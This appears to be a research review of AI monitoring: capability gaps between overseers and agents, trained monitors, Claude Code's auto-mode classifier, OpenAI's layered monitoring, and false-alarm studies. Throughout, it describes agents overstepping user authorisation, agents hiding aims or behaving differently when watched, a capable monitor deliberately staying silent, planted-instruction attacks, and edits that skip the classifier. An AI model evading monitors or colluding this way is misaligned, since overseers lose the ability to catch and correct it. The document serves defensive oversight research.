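| 2 | 58% | 6% |
| 3 | 56% | 3% |
| 4 | 52% | 2% |

When the first model and the final system are evenly matched as overseer and evader, even though the final system is 400 points more capable in general, the task itself must favour overseers. An evader only as capable as the first model would be 400 points behind. If the developer adds a model halfway between the two, the first model has a 200-point advantage as its overseer and wins 76% of the time. The halfway model has the same advantage over the final system, so both checks succeed 58% of the time (0.76 × 0.76).

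If the final system starts 400 points ahead, and overseers and evaders of equal ability are evenly matched, oversight has a 9% chance of success. Adding a halfway model cuts the gap at each step to 200 points, which raises the chance of success at each step to 24%. But both steps have to succeed, so the overall chance falls to about 6% (0.24 × 0.24). Adding more, smaller steps doesn't help, because each step's chance of success stays below 50% and every step has to succeed.

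A chain is worthwhile only if overseers have more than a slight advantage. With a 400-point general gap, two steps work better than one only if an overseer would beat an equally capable evader at least 73% of the time. Developers can test this condition before they build a chain, since the test only requires running a model against equally capable models.

Even a favourable chain of overseers gives only modest protection. If the first overseer started 400 points ahead on the task, oversight would succeed 91% of the time with one step and 94% with two. Multiplying the steps' chances of success assumes that the steps are independent. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that dependencies between real steps could make the errors better or worse.

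### Time horizons

Another measure of general ability is a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. When monitors can't read an agent's reasoning, the share of hidden side tasks that the agent completes undetected correlates with the ratio of the agent's time horizon to the monitor's.

By this measure, a monitor with a one-hour horizon is as far behind an agent with a four-hour horizon as a 15-minute monitor is behind a one-hour agent. Researchers can measure the two models separately and use the ratio to roughly estimate how they would perform as a pair. However, they can't tell from a correlation at what ratio monitoring stops working.

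### When the monitor isn't short of ability

A monitor can also fail at a task that is well within its abilities. *The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) tested nine models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, on a task that a 20-line program can do perfectly. In the task, an assistant serves several customers, one of whom asks for a personal detail, such as a delivery address. The monitor reads the exchange and must decide whether the assistant gave out another customer's data.

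Xu measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of leaks caught and the share of harmless answers approved. Guessing scores 50%. If harmless and leaking exchanges look different to a degree δ, on the same scale from 0 to 1 that Wan and colleagues used, no monitor that reads a single exchange can exceed

½ + ½δ.

This is equivalent to their limit on misses and false alarms. Xu controlled δ by choosing the leaked values. At δ = 0, the assistant gave a wrong address that looked just as plausible as the right one, and all nine models scored about 50%, the best possible score. At δ = 1, the leaked value was plainly the wrong type, such as the blood group "O+" instead of a delivery address. The simple program scored 100%, and the models averaged 60.9%.

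More capable models didn't clearly do better. The correlation between ability and performance was 0.15, although a sample of nine models could reveal only a large effect. Telling the monitors to check whether the value was the right kind for the field helped much more, raising their average from 58.9% to 83.8%. The same instruction made no difference when the leaked address looked plausible, because the monitors still had no way to recognise it.

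For those plausible leaks, the monitors needed more evidence as well as an instruction. Xu tried several combinations:

| What the monitor received | Average balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| An instruction to imagine a second run and compare the two | 50.4% |
| The customer's true value, without a rule for comparing | 68.2% |
| A real second run, with a rule for comparing | 90.0% |
| The customer's true value, with a rule for comparing | 100% |

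The system runs the request a second time after changing the other customers' data. If the answer changes, it probably depended on data that should have been irrelevant. This gives the monitor a second run, which Schneider's monitors lacked. Having the models imagine the second run did not work, because their guesses about it were right only 1.2% of the time.

Re-running the request to check an answer is difficult because language models word their answers differently each time. When the monitor compared only the requested detail, it caught 99.7% of leaks in that detail but only 1.4% of leaks elsewhere in the answer. When it compared the whole answer, it caught 90.4% of the leaks elsewhere but also flagged 75.7% of harmless answers.

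Xu's results also show that flawed test examples can distort measurements of models' abilities. An earlier version of the test used handwritten examples, and two leading language models approved all 40 sets. A simple statistical check then found that the leaked value was the larger or later one in 25 of 28 comparable pairs, which made the answer predictable. Correcting this overturned three findings, including one that a particular model could not be helped.

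These results are consistent with the evidence that more capable monitors generally do better. The monitors in Xu's test had to notice a specific inconsistency in a short exchange, and most apparently didn't look for it. A better instruction or a 20-line program is a cheaper fix for that kind of failure than a more capable model.

### Training small monitors

Training can improve a monitor without making it larger. In *StepGuard*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to judge both completed records of an agent's work and single actions before they run.

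The monitor's training examples came in groups of four records. In the first, the agent took an unsafe step. The second and third were identical up to that point, but in one the agent refused, and in the other it noticed the risk and found a safe way to finish. In the fourth, the agent used the same tools for harmless work, so that the monitor wouldn't learn to treat the tools themselves as suspicious.

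The monitor first learned from 3,000 examples with answers written by GPT-5.4, but it then flagged too many safe actions. A second stage of training gave more weight to whichever cases, safe or unsafe, the monitor was getting wrong more often. This left a gap in accuracy between safe and unsafe cases of 8 percentage points, compared with 13 for a standard version of the same training.

Zheng and colleagues compared the result with other monitors, including a model of the same size from *AgentDoG* (2026). The table gives accuracy on three sets of completed records and the average for two sets of single actions:

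| Monitor | ATBench | R-Judge | ASSE Security | Single actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 57.0% | 70.0% | 84.6% | 79.3% |
| StepGuard, the same model after training | 71.2% | 89.2% | 88.6% | 84.8% |
| AgentDoG, 4 billion parameters | 61.9% | 88.7% | 71.7% | 52.5% |
| LlamaGuard3, 8 billion parameters | 47.9% | 48.4% | 43.3% | 77.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.9% | 91.8% | 91.3% | 81.3% |

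On completed records, StepGuard and GPT-5.4 both average 83.0%, compared with 70.5% for the untrained model. The tie depends on ATBench, which uses the same scheme of tools and risks that StepGuard's training examples drew on. On the other two sets, StepGuard averages 88.9%, GPT-5.4 about 91.6%, and the untrained model 77.3%, so training still closed most of the gap with GPT-5.4.

It is less certain how well this carries over to other tests. *AgentDoG* reported that its 4-billion-parameter monitor slightly outscored GPT-5.2 on R-Judge, but in the comparison by Zheng and colleagues it performed close to chance on single actions. LlamaGuard3 had the highest accuracy of any monitor, 82.2%, on one of the two sets of single actions, but was below 50% on every set of completed records. The monitor that Yang and colleagues trained was similarly uneven.

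A small trained monitor can still be useful against a much more capable agent. *BraveGuard* (2026) trained guard models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on records of agents using computers. When the agent ran on GPT-5.5, the trained guards averaged 82% accuracy, compared with 39% for ready-made guards. One of the trained guards also scored 86% on records in a format it hadn't trained on. In a live test by Zheng and colleagues, StepGuard monitored an agent with about nine times as many parameters and cut the rate of successful attacks by 77%. The agent's success rate on ordinary tasks fell by 2.8 percentage points.

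Those attacks mostly came from outside the agent, as malicious instructions placed where it would read them. An agent that conceals its own aims is harder to monitor. *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026) tried to improve monitors for that case with artificial examples, and the best monitors levelled off at a partial AUC of about 0.81. Two ways of generating the examples led to a similar limit. The examples may have been too narrow, or there may be a limit to what a prompted monitor can infer from an agent's outward behaviour.

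### Better procedures for weak monitors

Designers can also change how a monitor evaluates each case. The monitor might question the agent or read a debate between two models about whether the agent misbehaved. It might also use more computation on each case, which helped weak monitors in tests by Guan and colleagues.

It is doubtful that such procedures can make up for a monitor's lack of ability. *No One Monitor Fits All* compared five procedures across five models and two kinds of task. GPT-4o's AUC rose by 0.31 when it judged a debate without seeing the agent's record. The weaker GPT-4o-mini improved less, whichever procedure it used. GPT-5 did well enough by simply reading the record.

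The gains were therefore largest for a model of middling capability. This fits the three-part curve, though two or three models are far too few to confirm it. A very weak monitor may not follow a debate well enough to benefit from it, while a strong one has less to gain. If so, procedures help least when the capability gap is widest.

*Reliable Weak-to-Strong Monitoring of LLM Agents* (Kale, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that a better-organised way of reading an agent's record let weaker monitors oversee stronger agents.

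The best procedure also varied with the monitor and the task, so developers can't assume that one from the literature will help. They have to test it with the monitor they will use.

### Why there is no single threshold

Suppose a monitor stops being useful when its chance of winning falls to 10%. In the framework of Engels and colleagues, that happens when it is 382 rating points behind on the task. The corresponding gap in general ability depends on how much evaders gain from each extra point of ability, and on how large a lead the overseer would have over an evader of its own ability:

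| Evader's gain per point of general ability | Gap if equals are evenly matched | Gap if the overseer leads its equals by 400 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 382 | 782 |
| 0.5 points | 763 | 1,563 |
| None | no limit | no limit |

The same pair of models could therefore be well within the limit on one task and far beyond it on another. Designers can sometimes move the limit by changing the task. If they require an agent to submit its work in a form that is easy to check, they increase the monitor's advantage without making the monitor more capable.

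The evidence a monitor sees can matter more than either model's ability, as it did with the plausible leaks in Xu's test. *How does information access affect LLM monitors' ability to detect sabotage?* found that current monitors often did better when they saw less of an agent's reasoning and actions. A measured threshold therefore applies only to monitors that receive the same evidence as the one in the test.

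The limit also depends on how many false alarms the operator will accept. Consider two monitors, one with an AUC of 0.80 and one with 0.95, and suppose that their scores for harmful and harmless actions follow bell curves of equal width. They would catch these shares of harmful actions:

| False alarm rate | AUC 0.80 | AUC 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 64% | 93% |
| 5% | 32% | 75% |
| 0.1% | 3% | 22% |

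The weaker monitor may be well worth running if false alarms take little effort to handle, but it misses almost everything it is meant to catch when the operator needs a false alarm rate of 0.1% or less.

A monitor that handles an agent's mistakes well may fail when the agent is trying to hide something. Kale and colleagues found that detection got substantially worse when agents knew they were being monitored. Test results for this situation are also hard to trust. *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (AISI, 2026) reports that the same monitor missed from 0.2% to 23% of successful attacks, depending on how the researchers generated them. A difference between two monitors may therefore come from the test cases rather than the capability gap.

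Many developers avoid a large capability gap. According to UK AISI, they typically use one frontier agent to monitor another. They can then no longer argue that the monitor is too weak to deceive anybody, and capable models tend to make the same mistakes. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that some of the properties that make agents possible to monitor are weakening faster than they expected. A developer who replaces the agent with a newer model therefore has to measure the monitor's miss rate again, even if the monitor is replaced with an equally new model.

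## Records from AI systems in use

Companies that run monitors on real work have many realistic cases, but nobody has checked most of them. The error rates they calculate for their monitors therefore depend heavily on how they found the harmful cases.

Some of the most detailed figures are for auto mode, the setting in which a classifier checks Claude Code's actions. Anthropic released it in March 2026. On 14 August it became the default for new sessions on individual and team plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

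### From the allowlist to the second look

A tool call is an agent's request to do something, such as run a command or edit a file. Auto mode handles each one roughly as follows:

1. Tools that can't change anything, such as file search, run without a check. Users can add rules that allow other tools.
2. Edits inside the project folder also run without a check, because people can review and undo them with version control, which keeps earlier versions of the files.
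3. Everything else goes to a fast filter. A language model answers only yes or no, with an instruction to lean towards blocking.
4. If the fast filter flags the action, the model looks at the same material again and reasons before answering. Claude Code blocks the action only if the second look also finds it dangerous.

At launch, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did both checks, whichever model was doing the work.

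Some users had already set Claude Code to allow every Python command, which would let the agent do almost anything unchecked. Auto mode suspends broad rules like this one, but Anthropic admits that its list of them will always be incomplete.

The classifier is instructed to judge what an action does rather than how the command looks. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier has to assess the script. Anything the agent decides to do on its own counts as unauthorised until the user approves it.

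An agent can also delegate work to a second agent, and the instructions it passes on then look as if they came from the user. The classifier therefore checks the task when it is delegated. It reviews the second agent's actions again when the results come back, but can then only add a warning.

After blocking an action, Claude Code tells the agent to look for a safer route and not to work around the block. If the blocks continue in an automated run, where nobody can take over the approvals, Claude Code ends the process. Anthropic later added "hard denies" for actions the classifier should never approve, such as sending secrets outside the company. To take one of these actions, a user has to leave auto mode or run the command by hand.

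### What the classifier doesn't see

Claude Code hides the agent's explanations from the classifier. It also hides the results of tool calls, because these can include web pages and files in which an attacker has planted instructions.

Suppose a file contains an instruction to post the project's passwords to a website, and the agent tries to follow it. The classifier isn't given the file, but it can still detect that the user didn't ask for the passwords to be posted there. A separate probe scans the results before the agent reads them and adds a warning if they look like an attack.

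The disadvantage is that the classifier often can't check facts. If the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked it up or made it up.

Anthropic also tested the classifier with other combinations of inputs. Adding the agent's messages and the tool results made it worse at catching overeager actions, in which the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised. Showing it only the tool calls gave the lowest miss rate, but it blocked actions that users had clearly requested.

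By August, Anthropic had started giving the classifier some facts from the system itself rather than from the agent's account of it. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, the classifier's input now shows which files have changed, and before a code upload, it shows whether the destination is public or private.

The safety company Apollo Research tested these changes by inserting artificial attacks into real coding records. The miss rate, measured partly on attacks that Anthropic had never seen, fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic didn't give the false alarm rate before and after, so some of the improvement could have come from blocking more actions overall.

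### Error rates at launch

Anthropic measured each stage on three sets of actions:

| Test set | Error | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by employees' agents | False alarms | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second look can only clear flagged actions, so each action it clears either lowers the false alarm rate or raises the miss rate. These figures imply that it cleared about 95% of the harmless actions that reached it and about 11% of the overeager ones.

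Suppose one action in 1,000 is harmful. In a million actions, the fast filter alone would stop 934 of the 1,000 harmful ones and block about 85,000 harmless ones. With the second look, auto mode would stop 830 and block about 4,000. The second look would prevent about 81,000 interruptions but let through about 100 more harmful actions. That is probably a good tradeoff for most programmers, but it might not be for someone working on a hospital's live database.

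The 17% is much less certain than the 0.4%. It corresponds to about 9 misses in 52 cases, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%. The sample could also be biased, because Anthropic collected these cases from sessions where an employee had refused the action or the action was flagged afterwards. Actions that nobody noticed aren't in the sample, and those may also be harder for a classifier to catch.

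In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user's request as consent. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed change to shared code) hasn't necessarily agreed to overwriting the code's history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

False alarms alone can produce many blocks, so a high number of blocks isn't evidence that a monitor is catching much. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at the payroll company Gusto included a block, and takes this as a sign that auto mode is having a real effect. But with a false alarm rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 checked actions would have a 10% chance of at least one block even if the agent did nothing wrong.

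The launch figures are also for Sonnet 4.6, which Sonnet 5 has since replaced as the default classifier. Operators can also choose another model. *Shall We Approve?* (2026), for example, ran an October version of Claude Code with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna as the classifier. The classifier's performance needs to be measured again each time the model changes.

### An independent test with ambiguous requests

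In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode in April 2026 and found far more misses. They wrote 128 requests to delete old code branches, cancel computing jobs, restart services or delete stored files. Each request had a fixed list of authorised targets, along with similar targets that the agent had to leave alone. For example, a user might ask the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" when somebody else had a job with almost the same name.

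The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something. Claude Opus labelled each one by comparing it with the list of authorised targets. A person checked 50 of the labels and agreed with 44.

| Actions | Unsafe, blocked | Unsafe, allowed | Safe, blocked | Safe, allowed | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Went to the classifier | 27 | 64 | 22 | 47 | 70.3% | 31.9% |
| Edits that skipped it | 0 | 51 | 0 | 42 | 100% | 0% |
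| All | 27 | 115 | 22 | 89 | 81.0% | 19.8% |

The classifier blocked 30% of the unsafe actions it checked and 32% of the safe ones, so on these totals it did no better than guessing.

Results differed widely between tasks, which the totals don't show. When the agent was cancelling jobs, auto mode blocked 15 of 32 unsafe actions and only 6 of 57 safe ones, so its decisions helped distinguish unsafe actions from safe ones. When the agent was restarting services, auto mode blocked 13 of 40 safe actions. Some of those 13 were repeats, because the agent retried blocked commands and each retry counted again.

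The main problem was more likely missing information than the classifier's lack of ability relative to the agent. The classifier couldn't see who owned each job, because Claude Code doesn't show it the results of the agent's searches. The agent was Sonnet 4.6, the model that Anthropic had named as the classifier a month earlier. Ji and colleagues also found that the classifier usually allowed a command with one wrong target and was more likely to flag a command with many targets. It seemed to be reacting to the size of an action instead of checking whether the user had authorised it.

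The unchecked edits are a separate weakness. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for a job, it often edited the file where the test environment kept its records, though it wasn't trying to evade the classifier. The test counted such an edit as deleting the stored file itself, but in an ordinary programming project it would change some code, and people could undo it. Real projects sometimes contain files that control running systems, so the gap matters more for people who manage servers than for someone building a website. *Shall We Approve?* found that edits in the working folder still skipped the classifier in October.

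The 17% and the 70.3% come from very different samples. Anthropic's 52 cases arose in its employees' normal work and were noticeable enough that someone objected or a later review found them. Ji and colleagues deliberately placed safe and unsafe targets side by side, and 56% of all the actions in their test were unsafe. They say their result doesn't contradict Anthropic's. Neither figure is a general miss rate for auto mode, which would depend on how vague users' instructions are and how often agents work on shared systems.

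Ji and colleagues also ran the same 128 tasks with no checks. The agent finished 38 of them safely, compared with 42 in auto mode. They ran each task only once, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

### Comparing flagged sessions

Anthropic compared real auto mode sessions with manual approval sessions from May and June 2026 for its decision to make auto mode the default. It used sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded how serious any harm was and how explicitly the user had requested it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 2.4% of the flagged auto mode sessions and 6.3% of the flagged manual approval sessions.

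These are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on what gets flagged. Suppose the two modes were equally safe, each with serious harm in 63 of 100,000 sessions, and the safety systems flagged all 63 in both. If they flagged 1,000 manual sessions overall, the share would be 6.3%. If they flagged 2,625 auto mode sessions, perhaps because a blocked action can also trigger a flag, the share would be 2.4%.

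Users also chose their own mode. Anthropic advises people to review actions by hand when they work on high-stakes infrastructure, where an error is most likely to count as serious, so manual sessions may have involved more dangerous work. The comparison could be biased in the other direction if people turned on auto mode for long, unattended tasks. Without the number of sessions of each type and a description of the work in them, the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of auto mode.

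Anthropic's controlled study of 1,053 paid testers avoids this problem because auto mode and the testers judged the same commands. Auto mode blocked far more of the planted dangerous commands than the testers did.

Anthropic also commissioned the company Trajectory Labs to test attacks that use planted instructions. With auto mode on, none of the attacks succeeded against three Claude models. However, only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with the permission checks off, so auto mode had almost no successful attacks to prevent.

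### OpenAI's layers of monitoring

OpenAI monitors the agents its own staff use. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (OpenAI, 2026) lists the layers of monitoring in place by October 2026: activation probes, a model that reviews the agent's work, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and a response by people.

Layers like these let a company check a huge amount of activity without paying for a careful look at all of it. The following example uses invented error rates for 10 million sessions, 1,000 of them harmful, and assumes that each layer passes only suspicious cases to the next:

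| Layer | Harmful cases missed | Harmless cases passed on | Harmful cases left | Harmless cases left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 10% | 1% | 900 | 100,000 |
| Model reviewer | 10% | 2% | 810 | 2,000 |
| Investigating agent | 5% | 10% | 770 | 200 |

People would have to read only about 970 cases, and nearly 80% of those would be harmful. But the layers together would miss 23% of the harmful sessions, although no single layer missed more than 10% of those that reached it. The later layers can't recover anything the probe missed.

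To find such misses, reviewers have to look at sessions that raised no alarm. OpenAI audits current internal traffic and tests its monitors on recorded incidents and simulated attacks. Audits need to be large because harm is rare. If reviewers read 3,000 random sessions that raised no alarm and found nothing wrong, up to about 0.1% of such sessions could still be harmful, at 95% confidence. That would be as many as 10,000 harmful sessions in 10 million.

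*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) found several weaknesses in the version of the monitoring systems that OpenAI was using in July.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for long tasks that failed during internal use in ways the company's pre-release tests hadn't covered. OpenAI paused internal access, then added monitoring of whole trajectories before restoring limited use. Checking one action at a time can miss a plan whose individual steps all look harmless.

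Some of OpenAI's other monitors can be much simpler. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), its training environments have no internet connection, and the work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet anyway. "The model never connects to the internet" is a safety property in the technical sense, and a program can check it without understanding the purpose of the model's actions.

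The same article reports that OpenAI can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. That is quick for a person, though an agent could run many commands in that time. Such a stop can limit harm that builds up gradually, but it can't take back a message the agent has already sent.

### Screening every answer

Companies also use small classifiers to check the answers that large models give to the public. OpenAI added activation classifiers to two of its GPT-5.6 models. These classifiers monitor the model's internal activity on sensitive subjects and can stop an unsafe answer while the model is still generating it.

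The main drawbacks of monitoring are extra computing and refusals of harmless requests. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) measured both, using separate classifiers trained to screen users' requests and the model's answers, mainly for help with weapons that could kill very large numbers of people. The classifiers increased the computing needed by 23.7% and refusals in ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. In a test with artificial attempts to get round the model's safeguards, they reduced the success rate from 86% to 4.4%.

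A 2026 follow-up, *Constitutional Classifiers++*, screened all traffic with a lightweight classifier and used a more compute-intensive one only on suspicious exchanges, much like the two stages of auto mode. It also used probes. The system needed a fortieth of the compute of a single classifier that read every exchange in full, and it refused 0.05% of production traffic. In a million harmless requests, 0.38% would be 3,800 wrong refusals and 0.05% would be 500. The comparison is approximate, because the 0.38% is an increase over an unguarded model and the 0.05% is a refusal rate.

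The saving comes from how rarely the expensive check runs. If the cheap check costs *c*₁ per request, the expensive one costs *c*₂, and a share *e* of requests goes on to the second check, then

average cost = *c*₁ + *e* × *c*₂.

Suppose the first check uses 0.5% as much computing as producing the answer, the second uses 25%, and the first sends 2% of requests on to the second. Checking then adds 1% to the computing on average. If the first check sent on 20% of requests, it would add 5.5%. A false alarm from the first check uses some extra computing, but the user still gets an answer unless the second check makes the same mistake.

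OpenAI accepted more wrong refusals in GPT-5.6. Its safeguards against hacking blocked roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those for earlier models, and OpenAI acknowledged that they could get in the way of harmless users. Those users can retry the request on a less capable model. This limits the harm from wrong refusals, because the weaker model can still answer most harmless questions and would presumably help an attacker less.

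### A capable monitor or a trusted one

Tarre (2026) reported in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* that in March 2026 OpenAI was using a frontier model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, to review its internal coding agents.

The case for using a capable model as the monitor is that most of the harm companies have reported so far comes from agents that misunderstand or overreach. In March, Anthropic said it didn't see its models pursuing goals of their own in practice. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 went beyond users' intentions more often than GPT-5.5 did, though still rarely. A monitor has no reason to hide another model's honest mistakes, so the best monitor for them is usually the one that misses the fewest at an acceptable false alarm rate. A capable model can also follow long, technical work that a small one can't.

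A weaker monitor is meant to guard against agents that misbehave on purpose. If a capable agent has learned to pursue a hidden aim, a monitor with similar training might have learned it too, and might let the agent's actions through. Testing can't rule this out, so some researchers prefer a monitor that seems too weak to deceive them.

A little algebra shows what the choice depends on. Let *m*_c be the capable monitor's miss rate when it is honest, *m*_w the weak monitor's miss rate, and *q* the chance that the capable monitor deliberately stays silent. The capable monitor then misses a share *q* + (1 − *q*)*m*_c of harmful cases. It beats the weak one if

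*q* < (*m*_w − *m*_c) / (1 − *m*_c).

If the capable monitor misses 10% and the weak one 40%, the capable monitor is better when *q* is below one third. If training cut the weak monitor's miss rate to 15%, that threshold would fall to about 6%.

Choosing *q* is difficult because it has to be the chance that the monitor stays silent *given that the agent is misbehaving on purpose*. That could be much higher than the chance that a randomly chosen capable model is deceptive. If the agent and the monitor are copies of the same model, whatever went wrong in one has probably gone wrong in the other. This is a more serious version of the problem with multiplying failure rates.

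A company can run both monitors, but the result depends on how it connects them. With miss rates of 10% and 40%, and assuming that honest errors are independent, the combined miss rates are:

| Arrangement | Capable monitor is honest | Capable monitor stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Capable monitor alone | 10% | 100% |
| Weak monitor alone | 40% | 40% |
| Either can raise the alarm | 4% | 40% |
| Capable monitor can dismiss the weak one's alarms | 46% | 100% |

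Letting either monitor raise the alarm is safest, but people then have to handle false alarms from both. Cascades are attractive because the second monitor can dismiss the first one's false alarms, but if the second monitor is the less trusted model, it can also dismiss real ones. A probe followed by a capable reviewer has this weakness if the reviewer can close a case on its own. Sending people a random sample of the dismissed alarms would help, because they would eventually notice if the reviewer kept dismissing real ones.

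Nobody has a good way to measure *q*. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI says it wants structured, evidence-based arguments about risk like those in other safety-critical industries. It acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because new complexity emerges each time AI becomes more capable.

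## Studies of false alarms and the people who answer them

Whichever monitor a company chooses, a person or a program has to respond to its alarms. A false alarm can interrupt work, take up a reviewer's time, and make that reviewer less attentive to the next alarm. The loss of attention is the hardest of these to estimate because it shows up later, when the monitor detects real harm and the reviewer ignores the alarm. Researchers call this the "cry wolf" effect and have studied it mostly in simulated cockpits and control rooms.

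### Laboratory work on unreliable alarms

In a typical experiment, a participant does a demanding task by hand, such as keeping a cursor on a moving target, while an imperfect alarm monitors for a separate problem. *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024) combined results from 22 studies of this kind. When the share of alarms that were real fell by 10 percentage points, the share that people obeyed without checking fell by about 7 points, and the share they checked rose by about 5. When fewer than roughly 70% of alarms were real, people were more likely to check an alarm than to obey it without checking. The figures for checking are less certain because they come from only three of the studies.

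Ignoring alarms can be sensible. Suppose 25% of alarms are real, the person can't check them, and missing a real alarm is as bad as answering a false one. Someone who ignores every alarm is right 75% of the time, while someone who answers a random 25% of them is right only 62.5% of the time (0.25² + 0.75²). If missing a real alarm were instead more than three times as bad as answering a false one, answering every alarm would be the better policy. Schuler describes a 1995 experiment by Bliss and colleagues in which just under 10% of participants ignored every alarm when 25% were real and answered every alarm when 75% were.

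Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, varied the share of alarms that were real from 10% to 90% in a simulated chemical plant. When participants could not check the alarms and half or fewer were real, most participants left many unanswered. When they could compare an alarm with other data, they ignored far fewer, even if checking took extra effort. They ignored alarms again when they were given more work on another task.

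False alarms can also change what people do when the alarm is silent. In a 2007 experiment by Dixon and colleagues, also described by Schuler, two groups used aids that were right 60% of the time. One aid's errors were all false alarms, and the other's were all misses. Misses made people less willing to rely on silence, while false alarms made them less willing to rely on either silence or alarms. The false-alarm group also did worse at the manual task than people with no aid. But student pilots in another 2007 study did better with an aid that gave four false alarms for every miss than with one that gave equal numbers of each, so there doesn't seem to be a general rule that false alarms do more damage than misses.

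Wickens and Dixon (2007) reviewed 20 studies to find the point at which an imperfect aid becomes worse than none. They used 35 data points from these studies to compare people's performance with and without the aid. The aid's reliability explained 41% of the variation, and the benefit disappeared when reliability fell to about 70%.

That figure is easy to misapply to AI monitors because the experiments made problems common, so that participants would see enough of them. When harm is rare, a monitor can score well above 70% and still be wrong in 98% of its alarms, as in the base-rate example.

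### Conflict alerts in air traffic control

Air traffic control software alerts controllers when it predicts that two aircraft will come too close together. In *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) looked for a cry wolf effect in radar and alert records for 495 of these alerts. The share of false alerts was 45% overall and ranged from 28% to 58% across centres. If false alerts dulled controllers' responses, the centres with more of them should have had more unanswered true alerts or slower responses.

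They had neither. Centres with more false alerts had more alerts that nobody acted on, but there was no evidence that those alerts were true. Controllers often changed an aircraft's course before the alert came. A conference paper on the same research, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (2009), covers 497 alerts at five facilities. It adds that aircraft lost their required separation no more often where false alerts were more common.

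Schuler's results, however, would predict that raising the share of false alerts from 28% to 58% cuts the share of alerts that people obey without checking by about 22 points. The findings differ partly because the laboratory figure counts a person who correctly ignores a false alarm as less compliant, whereas Wickens and colleagues looked at true alerts separately. The controllers also had a radar display and were already watching the traffic, so they resembled the participants in Manzey's experiments who could check. With only five facilities to compare, Wickens and colleagues could also have missed a modest cry wolf effect.

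I would expect most people who supervise AI agents to be worse placed than the controllers.

A programmer who returns to the screen to find a permission prompt hasn't been following the agent's work and has no equivalent of a radar display to check the command against.

Wickens and colleagues concluded that the alert software needed no substantial change. Two years earlier, *Human factors analysis of safety alerts in air traffic control* (Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai, 2007) had recommended changing both the alert algorithms and how the alerts appear. Both conclusions could be right, since a false alert can waste a controller's time without weakening the response to the next one.

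The reassuring result may also depend on how many alerts are real. In the 2009 study, 42% to 72% of alerts were real, depending on the centre. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) covers a system in West Africa that produced 315 conflict alerts in 11 months, of which experts judged 313 to be false. Two real alerts were too few to measure whether controllers were still responding to them properly.

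### Approving an agent's commands

A coding agent that asks permission before each command effectively raises an alarm every time, and nearly all of these alarms are false. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. This doesn't prove that users are careless, because most of the commands are harmless. Users also reject 39% of the plans the agent submits for approval, so they will push back when a decision seems worth their attention.

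Many users have also reduced the prompts they get. By Anthropic's count, 62% have either used the mode that skips permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. The designers of Auto GCAS feared that pilots would react the same way.

To find out how often people catch a dangerous command, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. They knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The swap changed only the text on the screen, so approving it did no damage. Auto mode's classifier judged the same commands:

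| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers stopped 13.6% of the commands and the classifier stopped 89%. Together they would have stopped 89.6%, so asking a person to approve everything would have added very little. The testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed. If their mistakes had been independent of the classifier's, they would have refused about 16.

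Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the two rates come from different people. The drop may have occurred because people stop reading after dozens of harmless prompts, or because the testers who reached 50 prompts were the ones who had clicked fastest from the start.

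Rare targets may also be easier to miss, apart from any effect of fatigue. The commentator Voss describes a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe in which trained observers searched images for targets. The observers missed about 7% of targets when targets were common and 30% or more when targets were rare, even after a warning.

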